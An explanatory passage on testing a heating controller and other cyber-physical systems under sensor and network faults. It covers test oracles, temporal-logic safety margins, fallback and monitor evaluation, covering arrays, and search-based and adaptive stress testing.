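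Delay on its own had little effect on success. Participants reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts with a one-way delay of either 15 ms or 300 ms. Unlike a car that keeps moving at 30 km/h, the wire stops when the operator does, so the operator can wait for the next image.

Packet loss affected the clinicians' opinion of the connection more than the outcome. At 5% loss, 28 of 32 attempts succeeded (87.5%), but all eight clinicians rated the connection unacceptable for the task. Errors, such as entering the wrong artery, rose from 0.56 to 1.19 per attempt. Clinicians' confidence and their acceptance of a connection followed picture quality more closely than perceived delay.

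Low bandwidth caused more packet loss than the researchers had set. The video software aimed for 30 megabits per second, so a link limited to 30 had no room for the extra data sent with each packet, and the queue filled up. About 4.5% of the video packets were lost, although random loss was set to 0.01%. Video delay rose to 87 ms, while commands, which travel in the other direction and need far less capacity, still took only 17 ms. Testers who measured only command delay would have judged this link to be good.

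The worst network in the study ran at 30 megabits per second, with a 250 ms delay, some jitter and 1% random loss. Success fell to 25 of 32 attempts, and errors rose to 1.91 per attempt. The measured loss of video packets, 5.4%, was the highest in the study, although the delay and random loss were not. The average time rose from 63.5 seconds on the best network to 94.3 seconds. That increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the increases over the two intermediate networks were.

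The overall success rate of 92.5% excludes a planned test at 25 megabits per second, which Chen and colleagues removed because the video froze and nobody could finish the task. That was sensible for a study with volunteers, but a manufacturer would have to keep the result because it shows where the operating conditions end.

Another weakness of the emulation is that the operator and the robot were in the same room. Two participants said they could hear the motors and used the sound to judge the robot's response. That sound bypassed the emulated network, and a distant operator would not hear it. The random losses were also independent of each other, and the study included no bursts or interruptions, the latter of which slowed Zhang and colleagues' participants more than any other fault.

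In a separate test with a second robot, Chen and colleagues compared an emulated network with the real connection it was based on, between buildings about 200 metres apart. The typical delays were similar. Commands took 8.0 ms on the emulated network and 8.6 ms on the real one, and video took 12.9 ms and 16.8 ms respectively. All nine attempts on each network succeeded. The real connection was good, so the comparison doesn't show whether emulation can reproduce a bad one.

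### Where in a process the connection breaks

For many devices, a complete break matters more than a delay of a fraction of a second. The heating controller can easily wait half a second for a schedule, but the effect of a broken link depends on when it fails. If the link fails before the planner sends a new schedule, the controller keeps the old one. If it fails just after the schedule arrives, the controller has the new schedule, but the planner never receives the confirmation and may still treat the old one as current.

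In *Specialized path-based technique to test Internet of Things system functionality*, Klima, Bures and colleagues (2023) developed a systematic way to choose these points. They first draw the process as a graph, in which each node is an action or a decision and each edge is a step from one node to the next. They then estimate the probability that the connection is down at each edge, and set a threshold. Linked edges whose probability is at or above the threshold form a zone without a connection.

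Suppose the edges that need home broadband have a probability of 5%, and those that need a resident's phone in an underground car park have 30%. A threshold of 20% puts only the phone's steps in a zone, while a threshold of 5% also includes the broadband steps. Since the probabilities are estimates, it makes sense to generate tests for more than one threshold.

An *entry node* is where the process can enter the zone, and an *exit node* is where it can leave. In the paper's example, a mobile device carries out four steps, *n*5 to *n*8, without a connection. The process can enter at *n*5 or *n*7 and leave at *n*5 or *n*8. Node *n*5 is both an entry and an exit node because it is a decision, after which the process either continues inside the zone or leaves immediately.

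A test is a path from the start of the process to an end. The paper's sample path passes through *n*1 to *n*5, then *n*7, *n*8, *n*15 and *n*16. Klima and colleagues define two coverage criteria for a set of such paths:

- EachBorderOnce requires the tests to visit every entry and exit node at least once, with an exit somewhere after each entry. The sample path visits *n*5, *n*7 and *n*8, so it satisfies this criterion alone.
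- AllBorderCombinations requires every pair of entry and exit nodes that a path inside the zone connects. These are *n*5 to *n*8, *n*7 to *n*8, and *n*5 to itself. The pair *n*7 to *n*5 also counts if the steps inside the zone lead back that way. To exercise the turn at *n*5, a test takes the process there and straight out again.

Both criteria count a visit to a node regardless of how the process reached it. For example, the sample path reaches *n*7 from *n*5, when the connection is already down, so it counts as a visit to *n*7 without testing a connection that fails just before that step. The paper also defines a stricter criterion, which requires the process to enter the zone at one node of the pair and leave it at the other, but does not evaluate it. A team using the method would do well to adopt the stricter criterion.

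Long processes have many possible paths, and each step of a test takes time. Klima and colleagues therefore compared three algorithms that search for a short set of tests. The first joins the shortest paths between the nodes that the tests must visit. The second is an ant colony algorithm, in which simulated ants explore the graph and leave stronger trails on better paths. The third adapts an established method that does not specialise in connection faults.

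Across 150 process models, the ant algorithm needed the fewest steps on average for AllBorderCombinations, 18% fewer than the shortest-path algorithm and 25% fewer than the adapted method. For EachBorderOnce, it tied with the shortest-path algorithm and needed 10% fewer steps than the adapted method. No algorithm was best on every model. For AllBorderCombinations, the ant algorithm was best on 93 models, and each of the others was best on 13 or 14. The researchers recommend running all three and keeping the best result, which adds little work because the searches run on a computer before testing begins.

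Only 11 of the 150 models came directly from documented real projects. The researchers made the others by moving the zones in those models, imitating their structure or using a generator. They measured effort by counting steps and used simulated defects, so the study doesn't show how many faults the tests would find in a commercial product. Teams using the method also have to decide how long each outage lasts and what to check.

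### During an outage and after reconnection

Klima and colleagues suggest questions for both stages. During an outage, the device should store its data, other devices should notice that it is missing, and the user should learn that some functions are unavailable. Afterwards, the stored data should arrive complete and in order, and any interrupted transaction should either finish or cancel cleanly. For the heating controller, these questions could lead to the following tests:

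| What to check | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Cut the link for longer than the memory can store readings | A gap that nobody reports |
| Duplicated data | Let readings through but block the confirmations | The planner stores the same readings twice |
| Stale commands | Queue a schedule, change the target by hand, then reconnect | The old schedule overrides the resident |
| Order of events | Reconnect after a day and upload the stored readings | The planner treats yesterday's temperature as current |
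| Notice to the user | Cut the home's broadband and watch the resident's phone | No warning arrives |

A test for lost data can miss a fault if the outage is too short. If the controller stores one reading a minute from each of its three sensors, a memory that holds 2,000 readings fills in about 11 hours, so a one-hour test would pass without ever filling it. Once the memory is full, the controller must discard either the oldest readings or the newest, and the team should check that it discards the ones the designers intended.

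If the controller sends readings and receives no confirmation, it cannot tell on its own whether the readings or the confirmation was lost. The safe choice is to send the readings again, but this can create duplicates, so the planner needs a unique number on each reading to recognise a repeat. Commands can be duplicated too. Repeating a command to set the target temperature to 20 °C does no harm, but repeating a command to raise it by 1 °C makes the house a degree too warm.

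The controller's rule against old schedules is also harder to apply after an outage. If a power cut resets the controller's clock to 2020, every new schedule appears to come from the future. Numbering the schedules avoids this, but if the planner restarts and begins numbering from 1 again, the controller may reject every new schedule as outdated. The team should test a power cut and a planner restart together with the lost connection.

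When a device loses its connection, it normally can't warn the resident, because the warning would travel over the same link. The cloud service has to detect the lost connection and send the warning itself. Smartwatch tests by Aly and colleagues showed that this can take most of a minute. That delay is harmless for home heating but could be serious for a patient with a heart monitor.

Recovery can take far longer than detection. Many programs wait longer after each failed attempt to reconnect, to avoid overloading the service. Suppose the heating controller tries again after 1 minute, then after another 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no upper limit. The link fails at 16:00, while the controller is following a schedule for an empty house, and returns at 20:20. The controller made its last attempt at 20:15, and its next one is due at 00:31. It therefore keeps the house at 18 °C, with the residents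 at home, for more than four hours after the connection has recovered.

A five-minute outage would not reveal this fault, because the controller would reconnect within two minutes of the link's return. The team has to test long outages and restore the link just after a failed attempt, when the controller has the longest wait before it tries again. An upper limit of 15 minutes between attempts would fix the problem for one house. But a regional outage can cut off thousands of controllers at once, and they may all reconnect together. Adding a random wait to each attempt spreads out the reconnections, which the team can check by simulating many controllers at once.

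An intermittent connection can be worse than one that stays down. Uploading at 50 readings per second, the controller needs about 86 seconds to send a day's data. If the link works for only a minute at a time and the upload restarts from the beginning after each break, it never finishes. The controller may also reset its waiting time after each brief connection and report that it is online, so the planner and the resident get no warning that the newest readings are missing.

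## Deciding whether the device passed

After a test, the team must decide from the recorded temperatures, commands and warnings whether the device behaved acceptably. This is hard when an input is corrupted, because there is often no single correct output. When the living-room reading sticks at 22 °C and the hallway cools, one controller might use the hallway reading to heat the house to 20 °C, another might heat it only to 19 °C, and a third might warn the resident first and start heating ten minutes later. All three responses could be acceptable. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem, and *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes it as a central challenge in testing learned models.

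Stopping isn't always safe. A warehouse robot that loses its camera can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision, and a boiler that stops in winter lets the house go cold. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes a child with diabetes whose glucose sensor sometimes gave falsely low readings, mainly when something pressed on it. In response, the automatic pump reduced or suspended insulin, and the child's blood sugar often rose too high afterwards.

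Judging each command separately doesn't help much. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that failures often come from a series of decisions that each look plausible. Leaving the boiler off for another 15 minutes is reasonable at almost any moment of the January night, but 40 such decisions in a row bring the house down to 18 °C.

### Four kinds of test oracle

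A limit that the device must never break is the easiest oracle to apply. The team can check that the hallway stayed above 18 °C without knowing the right boiler command at 19:40. They still need the separate thermometer from the first section. A further reason for it is that when a sensor has a constant offset, the controller adjusts the heating or cooling until the wrong reading matches the setpoint, so the recorded temperature looks normal (Chahine and Noura, 2026, *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*). The team also needs an upper limit, because a controller that kept the house at 30 °C all night would pass a test with only a lower limit.

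The team can also run the same scenario with and without the fault and compare the results. In simulation, both runs can use the same weather, residents and random numbers, so any difference comes from the fault. It matters what the team compares, because if the boiler starts ten minutes later in one run, the commands differ but the room temperature barely changes.

Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, measured this difference in a simulated building with 20 zones. The controller increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. One version used imperfect sensor readings, and a reference version used the true values. Their decisions differed 2.6% of the time with ordinary sensor errors and 7.0% with eight times the normal drift, yet air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Saad Saoud attributes this to unnecessary and missed increases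 roughly balancing out, and to the air responding too slowly for one wrong decision to matter. The simulated drift wandered up and down at random, so a steady offset could do more harm.

This kind of comparison can't detect a mistake that occurs in both runs. In Saad Saoud's simulation, even the reference version left carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million 41% of the time, so a controller could match it and still provide poor air quality. Similarly, *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that comparing new software with an older version can't reveal faults already present in the older version.

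A metamorphic relation is a rule for what should happen to the output when the tester changes the input in a known way. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) illustrates the idea with a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that the program returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2.

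If a test of the heating controller is moved one week later with the same weather and residents, the boiler commands should stay almost the same. Lowering the outdoor temperature by 5 °C should never reduce the total heat supplied overnight. A relation can also test the response to a fault. A living-room reading stuck at 24 °C differs more from the hallway reading than one stuck at 22 °C, so the warning should come at least as early and the house should stay at least as warm.

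These relations need a tolerance. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests software that combines sensor data from several vehicles, warns that requiring exactly equal results can produce many false positives, because detected positions shift slightly from run to run. A relation can also hold when both runs are wrong; for example, a controller that never heats would pass the test with the lower outdoor temperature.

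The remaining oracle is a permitted loss of performance. The team might accept a house that is 1 °C cooler and uses 15% more gas during a fault. Saad Saoud set such limits before running the simulations: disagreement on 10% of decisions, a change of 2 percentage points in the time above 1,000 parts per million, or a loss of one point on a 100-point comfort scale. None of the 48 combinations of controller and fault level reached any of these limits. But switching off the extra ventilation altogether added only 7 percentage points to the time above 1,000 parts per million, so a fault could cancel more than a quarter of the controller's benefit to air quality and still pass.

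A ratio can also make the more accurate model look worse. If one model's typical error rises from 0.2 to 0.6 °C during a fault and another's rises from 0.8 to 1.0 °C, the first has a much larger relative loss but is still more accurate. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* therefore reports the error on clean data and the worst error under a fault alongside the relative loss.

### The safety margin

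A simple pass or fail hides how close the device came to breaking a limit. Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on values that change over time, can supply a number instead. Suppose a room must always stay between 16 and 26 °C. Under the rules in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the margin is *T* − 16 for the lower limit and 26 − *T* for the upper one, and "and" takes the smaller of the two. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole test:

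$$\rho = \min_{t}\;\min\bigl(T(t)-16,\;26-T(t)\bigr)$$

Here is the calculation for a night on which a sensor fault leaves the heating off until a fallback takes over:

| Time | *T* | *T* − 16 | 26 − *T* | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 22.0 °C | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 21:00 | 19.5 °C | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 00:00 | 17.2 °C | 1.2 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 03:00 | 16.4 °C | 0.4 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 06:00 | 17.9 °C | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
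| 09:00 | 19.6 °C | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The smallest value is 0.4 °C, so the device narrowly passes. If the fallback had then overheated the room to 26.3 °C, the margin would have been −0.3 °C and the device would have failed. The closer the margin is to zero, the smaller the temperature change that would reverse the verdict, as *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) explains.

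Even this pass is doubtful, because the table has only one reading every three hours. If the room cooled by 0.75 °C an hour until the heating started and then warmed by 0.5 °C an hour, it reached a low of about 15.8 °C shortly before 02:00, and the device failed between two readings. A thermometer accurate only to half a degree could also hide a failure.

The margin also doesn't reflect duration, so a minute at 15.9 °C scores the same as a whole night at that temperature. Margins in different units can't be compared directly either. In the stuck-sensor test in the second section, the better controller warned 3.5 hours before its deadline, when the hallway was 0.5 °C above its limit. Which margin is numerically smaller depends on the units, so the team has to put both on a common scale before combining them.

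Near misses are good places to look for failures. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) predicted a simulated car's possible next positions to find near misses, then varied the conditions around each one. This exposed 129% more failures than random testing and 38% more than an existing failure predictor.

### Testing the fallbacks

A fallback can start too late, start when nothing is wrong, or fail to hand back control properly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for every condition the device monitors, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and who resolves the event. Without a deadline, testers can't say whether a response was late. For the heating controller, the tests might look like this:

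| Fallback | Late triggering | False triggering | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject stale data | Deliver a schedule just over the age limit | Deliver one just under the limit | Send a fresh schedule and check that the controller follows it |
| Hold the last good value | Cut off the living-room readings for hours on a cold night | Drop a single reading | Restore the readings after the room has cooled by 3 °C |
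| Switch to a simple rule | Stick the living-room reading at 22 °C | Let the sun warm the living room by 3 °C | Free the sensor and watch for repeated switching |
| Stop the boiler | Stick a reading at 17 °C in mild weather | Inject one reading of 34 °C | Cool the house and check that heating resumes |
| Ask a human | Check that the warning arrives before its deadline | Run a normal winter and count the warnings | Let the resident answer after the fault has cleared |

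Holding the last value is safe only briefly. In a house with an *RC* of 30 hours, at 21.5 °C indoors and −10 °C outdoors, the temperature falls by about half a degree in the first 30 minutes without heating. The held value is then half a degree too high, and the error keeps growing. Saad Saoud's controllers kept their previous action when a reading was missing and coped well with 20% missing data. But the simulation barely tested long gaps because it dropped readings independently. Four readings in a row, an hour's worth, would go missing only about once in 600 attempts.

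Protective software can also make normal operation worse. When Saad Saoud replaced each reading with the median of the last three, wrong decisions rose from 2.6% to 6.3%, because the controller responded later. Testers therefore also need to run the protective software with no faults present.

A detector with a single threshold may switch back and forth when its signal hovers around it. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned cooling controller for hotels that uses two thresholds, with a rule-based controller as the fallback. The learned controller can take over after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or an operator can switch it on. It loses control when the measured rate reaches 60%. A test that holds the rate at 50% should therefore cause no switching. The controller has so far run only in "shadow" mode, where it computes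 valve positions but doesn't send them, so these thresholds are untested in real operation.

A device can switch repeatedly even when each recovery action is sensible. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a drone in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones. If wind pushes it into one zone, its recovery rule sends it backwards into the other, then forwards again.

Whether a device passes can depend on when the test issues a command. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues tested their own search-and-rescue drone system. Their program waited until a simulated drone reached a chosen state, then issued a command after a set delay. One test told the drone to switch to manual control during take-off. The drone ignored the command in every run with a delay of up to one second, in 65% of runs with a delay of one to five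 seconds, and in none with a longer delay. A team that always waited six seconds would have missed the fault. In another case, the drone returned to automatic control and followed an old target position, which made it fly jerkily.

Chambers and colleagues used an oracle that marks each test as pass, fail or invalid. A test is invalid, rather than a pass, if the drone never reached the situation under test. Of 11,160 simulated flights, 77 failed, and the researchers grouped these into 11 cases. Eight were real faults, only one of which the developers had found during 18 months of normal work. The other three were errors in the oracle, which treated two flight modes as different when the autopilot treats them as the same. Testers therefore have to check the oracle as well as the device when a test fails.

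### Late alarms and false alarms

Detecting a fault doesn't help if the response comes too late. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car wrong commands, such as one that made it skip a required checkpoint. Without a monitor, the car completed its mission in 44% of 108 runs. A monitor that checked only the current state detected the problem in 41% of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44% because it often intervened too late. A monitor that predicted where each command would lead detected the problem in 59% of runs and raised the success rate to 73%. It also triggered the fallback about 5 times per run instead of 30.

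A monitor's false alarms can do more harm than the failures it is meant to prevent. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms controlled by learned models. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time, and each alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. With one of the models, this monitor caught 87.9% of failures. It also stopped 7.25% of the runs that would have succeeded, although the researchers had set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

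Their calculation of whether this is worthwhile comes down to a balance:

$$p\,d\,S = (1-p)\,f\,K$$

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail without a monitor, *d* the share of those failures that the monitor catches, *S* the saving per catch, *f* the false-alarm rate and *K* the cost of a false alarm. The researchers set the cost of one restart equal to that of ten typical successful runs. Measured in restarts, *S* is about 0.09 and *K* about 1.24. With *p* at 0.137, the monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. In 1,000 runs, it catches about 121 failures, saving the equivalent of 11 restarts, but it also raises about 63 false alarms, which cost the equivalent of 78.

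The saving is small partly because the alarms come late, on average at step 133 of 220. In half of the 66 failures, a scripted recovery movement would at some point have had an estimated 50% or better chance of success, but typically only until about step 64.

The result also depends on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the study was a run that exceeded its time limit, with no damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one restart, and a timely alarm prevented that damage. *S* would rise to 1.09 and *K* to about 1.40, since a restarted task might itself end in damage. The break-even rate would then be about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using.

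Changing a monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms makes it miss more failures, and vice versa. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) presents a robot monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold after release. On one set of simulated tasks, adjusting it after every run cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. Adjusting it only after successful runs gave 8.2% false alarms and caught 94% of failures. The false-alarm rate also rose to 19–37% when the robot's conditions changed in several ways and failures became common, so a rate measured under stable conditions may not hold when conditions change.

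Real sensor faults in home heating are much rarer than failures in these robot tests. Chahine and Noura cite an earlier detector for simulated heating and cooling systems that caught 85% of faults with 3% false positives. If that meant a 3% chance of a false alarm on each day without a fault, a household would get about 11 false warnings a year. With one real fault every ten years, that is roughly 110 false warnings per fault, and the resident might well ignore the real warning. *Glucose alarms approach with flash glucose monitoring system* describes the same problem, known as alarm fatigue, in people with diabetes. Asking a human is therefore a weak fallback if it happens too often.

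### Who sets the pass mark

The EU's AI Act and the vehicle standards in the second section leave most of these numbers to the manufacturer. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting thresholds as an explicit trade-off between missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. Someone still has to choose how much weight each of these gets, and that choice can determine which design comes out best. When Saad Saoud gave the most weight to energy use, the best practical option was to never increase the ventilation. The controller that used raw sensor readings came out best when comfort had the most weight, and the one that filtered them came out best when air quality did.

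The manufacturer's interests may differ from the resident's, because the manufacturer pays for the support calls that false warnings cause, while the resident bears the consequences of a missed fault. Users can set some limits themselves, as people with glucose monitors do for high and low blood sugar, according to *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*. A resident could likewise choose to be warned at 19 °C instead of 18 °C. But few residents could judge how many hours two thermometers should disagree before the controller stops relying on one of them, so the manufacturer has to set that limit and test it.

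The right balance also depends on the home. If an 85-year-old lives alone, the controller should switch to its simple rule at the first lasting disagreement between sensors, even if switching wastes some gas on sunny afternoons. In an empty holiday house that only needs to stay above 5 °C, it can wait much longer before switching. A manufacturer that sells one controller for both has to test it against the stricter requirement or offer two settings and test each.

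## Choosing which combinations to run

In use, the heating controller can meet several faults and conditions at once, so the team has to decide which combinations to test. Suppose it lists these values:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Living-room sensor | Healthy, offset, stuck, noisy, silent | 5 |
| Network | Good, slow, losing packets, down | 4 |
| Sensor battery | Full, half full, nearly empty | 3 |
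| Occupancy | Nobody home, people moving about, one person sitting still | 3 |
| Software | The current version and the two before it | 3 |
| Season | Winter, spring, summer, autumn | 4 |

These make 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 2,160 combinations. In simulation, at about a second each, the team can run them all in 36 minutes. On a hardware rig, at 14.5 hours each, they would take more than three and a half years.

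### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* factors appears at least once. With *t* = 2, engineers call this pairwise testing. The six factors have 200 pairs of values, such as a stuck sensor in winter, and each test covers 15 of them. The sensor and the network alone have 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, and a test can cover only one of those, so the team needs at least 20 tests, or about 12 days on the rig. Covering every combination of values of any three factors takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests, or 48 days.

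For three factors with two values each, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Living-room sensor | Person at home | Broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In shade | Moving | Working |
| 2 | In shade | Sitting still | Down |
| 3 | In sun | Moving | Down |
| 4 | In sun | Sitting still | Working |

Any two columns of the table contain all four pairs, but the table leaves out the corner case from the first section, in which a person sits still, the sun falls on the sensor and the broadband is down. A different set of four tests also covers every pair and does include that case, so pairwise testing finds a three-way failure only by luck. If the team suspects a particular combination, it should add that test by hand.

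The savings grow with the number of factors. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any *t* of *n* factors, with *v* values each, is proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n*. In its example of a phone app that has to work on 172,800 configurations, covering every pair takes 29 tests, every combination of three factors takes 137, and every combination of six takes 9,168.

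Some combinations can't occur. For example, the oldest software version might not run with a nearly empty battery. The team has to rule out these combinations before a program builds the array, because deleting tests from the finished array could leave other pairs untested.

When a test fails, the team can narrow down the cause by ruling out every pair of values that also appears in a test that passed. This assumes that the bad pair always causes a failure. With exactly 20 tests, the method cannot rule out the pair of sensor and network values in a failed test, because each of those pairs appears only once. The team then needs further tests that change one value at a time.

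Pairwise coverage can also measure tests that a team chose in some other way. If its existing scenarios contain 150 of the 200 pairs, they cover 75%. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging sets of simulated driving tests, combines this measure with the coverage of single values, because driving failures often come from how the situation and the car's behaviour interact.

### How many factors real failures involve

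The argument for covering only small combinations rests on failure records. NIST began studying in 1999 how many factors had to coincide to trigger each failure. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures:

| Factors involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
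| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise testing would have missed 3% of the medical device failures but 38% of those in network security. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, added more systems in training slides and still reported no failure that needed more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all four-way to six-way combinations can be, within reason, "effectively exhaustive", though such testing does not guarantee finding every defect.

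These records may undercount complex failures, because someone had to notice each failure and work out its cause, which is harder when eight conditions have to coincide.

They also come from conventional software. NIST suggests that failures involve few factors because programs contain few branches that depend on many variables. In five aircraft systems, 74% of 7,685 branch conditions used one variable and 94% used at most two. A neural network usually computes its output from all its inputs together, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. The explanation still applies to the preprocessing, fallbacks and communication software around the model.

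Some evidence suggests that small combinations are informative for learned models too. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of five image and text classifiers, for example by blurring or brightening pictures. If disturbances act independently, a classifier that is right 90% of the time with one, 80% with another and 70% with a third should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time with all three. Because disturbances often interact, the researchers trained a second model on the results for one and two disturbances to predict the results for three and four. The overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifiers.

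But that error is for accuracy averaged over many combinations, and a single combination that fails badly can barely change the average. The classifiers also judged one input at a time, while a heating controller's decisions affect its later readings.

*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment with software that detects objects in photographs. Tests covering all two-, three- and four-way combinations did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. One likely reason is that a covering array includes rare combinations about as often as common ones, so the share of tests passed does not estimate reliability in use.

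An array also reduces continuous quantities, such as temperature and delay, to a few values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a remedy in which the array sets only a range for each quantity. A program then draws exact values from those ranges, often according to how common they are on real roads. It also groups similar dangerous cases so that the team tests one from each group.

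### When a fault begins and how long it lasts

A test that combines a stuck sensor with a failed link does not specify which fault occurs first, or whether the link fails before or after the planner's latest schedule arrives.

The team can add the fault's starting time and duration as factors. With four values each, the number of combinations rises to 34,560, but the minimum for pairwise coverage stays at 20 tests because no two factors have more than 20 pairs of values. Four starting times still cover very little of the day. If a failure occurs only when the outage begins in one particular quarter-hour, four quarter-hours picked at random from the day have about a 4% chance of including that one.

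Six events, such as a stuck sensor, a lost link, a power cut, a planner restart, a manual change of target and the residents' return, can occur in 720 orders. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* gives 10 tests that together include every order of any three of six events, with other events allowed in between. In the failure reports NIST reviewed, failures generally depended on whether one event happened before another, not on whether it happened immediately before.

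Changing the order of the tests can also change the result. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, gives an example of six tests that cover every pair of values of four on/off inputs. In their original order, the tests miss a fault that appears only when the system is already in a certain state, but swapping the third and fourth tests exposes it. The researchers prove that to have every pair of values followed at some point by every other pair, a team must run two covering arrays in a row. For the heating controller, that means at least 40 tests without a reset. These tests still don't specify how much time passes between the events.

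### Search-based testing

In search-based testing, the result of each test guides the choice of the next. A program usually looks for scenarios with a smaller safety margin, meaning the device came closer to breaking a limit.

Take the stuck-sensor test from the second section, with the controller that warns and starts the boiler once its two temperatures have differed by 2 °C for an hour. The margin is the lowest hallway temperature minus 18 °C. A short search might go like this:

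| Test | Outdoor temperature | Time constant *RC* | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 °C | 30 hours | 0.53 °C | Start here |
| 2 | −5 °C | 30 hours | 0.70 °C | Margin grew, so go back |
| 3 | −10 °C | 20 hours | 0.06 °C | Margin shrank, so continue from here |
| 4 | −15 °C | 20 hours | −0.18 °C | Failure found |

The first three tests all pass, so a plain pass or fail would not have shown the program which way to go.

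The search found a failure, but not the worst one. In all four tests, the house was at 21.5 °C when the reading stuck. If both the house and the reading start at 20 °C, the margin is −0.92 °C, even with the same weather and house as in the first test. A search can also keep testing scenarios near one weakness and miss others. If it starts on a cold night and takes small steps, it may never reach the mild days on which a reading stuck too low overheats the house fastest. Starting from several random scenarios makes this less likely.

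A search may also keep finding near copies of the same failure, so a team can make variety one of the search's goals. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a search for simple scenarios that trigger many different interactions among driverless cars. The search produced more varied interactions than existing methods, which should make dangerous behaviour easier to find.

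### Adaptive stress testing

The smallest margin may require an absurd coincidence, such as 20 sensor errors in a row that all point the wrong way. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define the objective as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

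Here *a* is the disturbance at each step, *s* is the state of the simulation, and *E* is the set of states that count as failures. For the heating controller, a step could last 15 minutes, a disturbance could be a sensor error or a lost schedule, and *E* could be all states where an occupied house is below 18 °C.

A program called the solver chooses the disturbances and learns from the results:

1. The solver resets the simulator.
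2. It chooses a disturbance.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the device respond and moves on one step.
4. The simulator returns the probability of what happened and whether the device has failed.
5. The solver receives a reward, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until the device fails or time runs out.
6. It uses the rewards to improve its choices and starts another run.

Without its optional parts, the reward is

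$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the device has failed}\\ -\alpha & \text{if time has run out without a failure}\\ \log P(a) & \text{at any other step}\end{cases}$$

The penalty *α* is large, so that any failure scores better than no failure. The logarithm of a disturbance's probability is negative, and lower for less likely disturbances. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward ranks failures by how likely they are. Three disturbances with a 10% chance each add up to −6.9, while one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2. If both cases lead to failure and the remaining steps are equally likely, the solver should select the three common disturbances.

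In one example from Koren and colleagues, a car 35 metres from a crossing approaches at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian starts to cross. The solver controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. An extra penalty for ending far from a collision helps it find collisions sooner. In another example, which tests software that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, the solver sets only the starting values of the simulator's random number generators. It found a near collision caused by the pilots' responses to the warnings.

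One common solver, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a record of the disturbances it has tried in each state. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives its rule for choosing the next one, which is to take the disturbance with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

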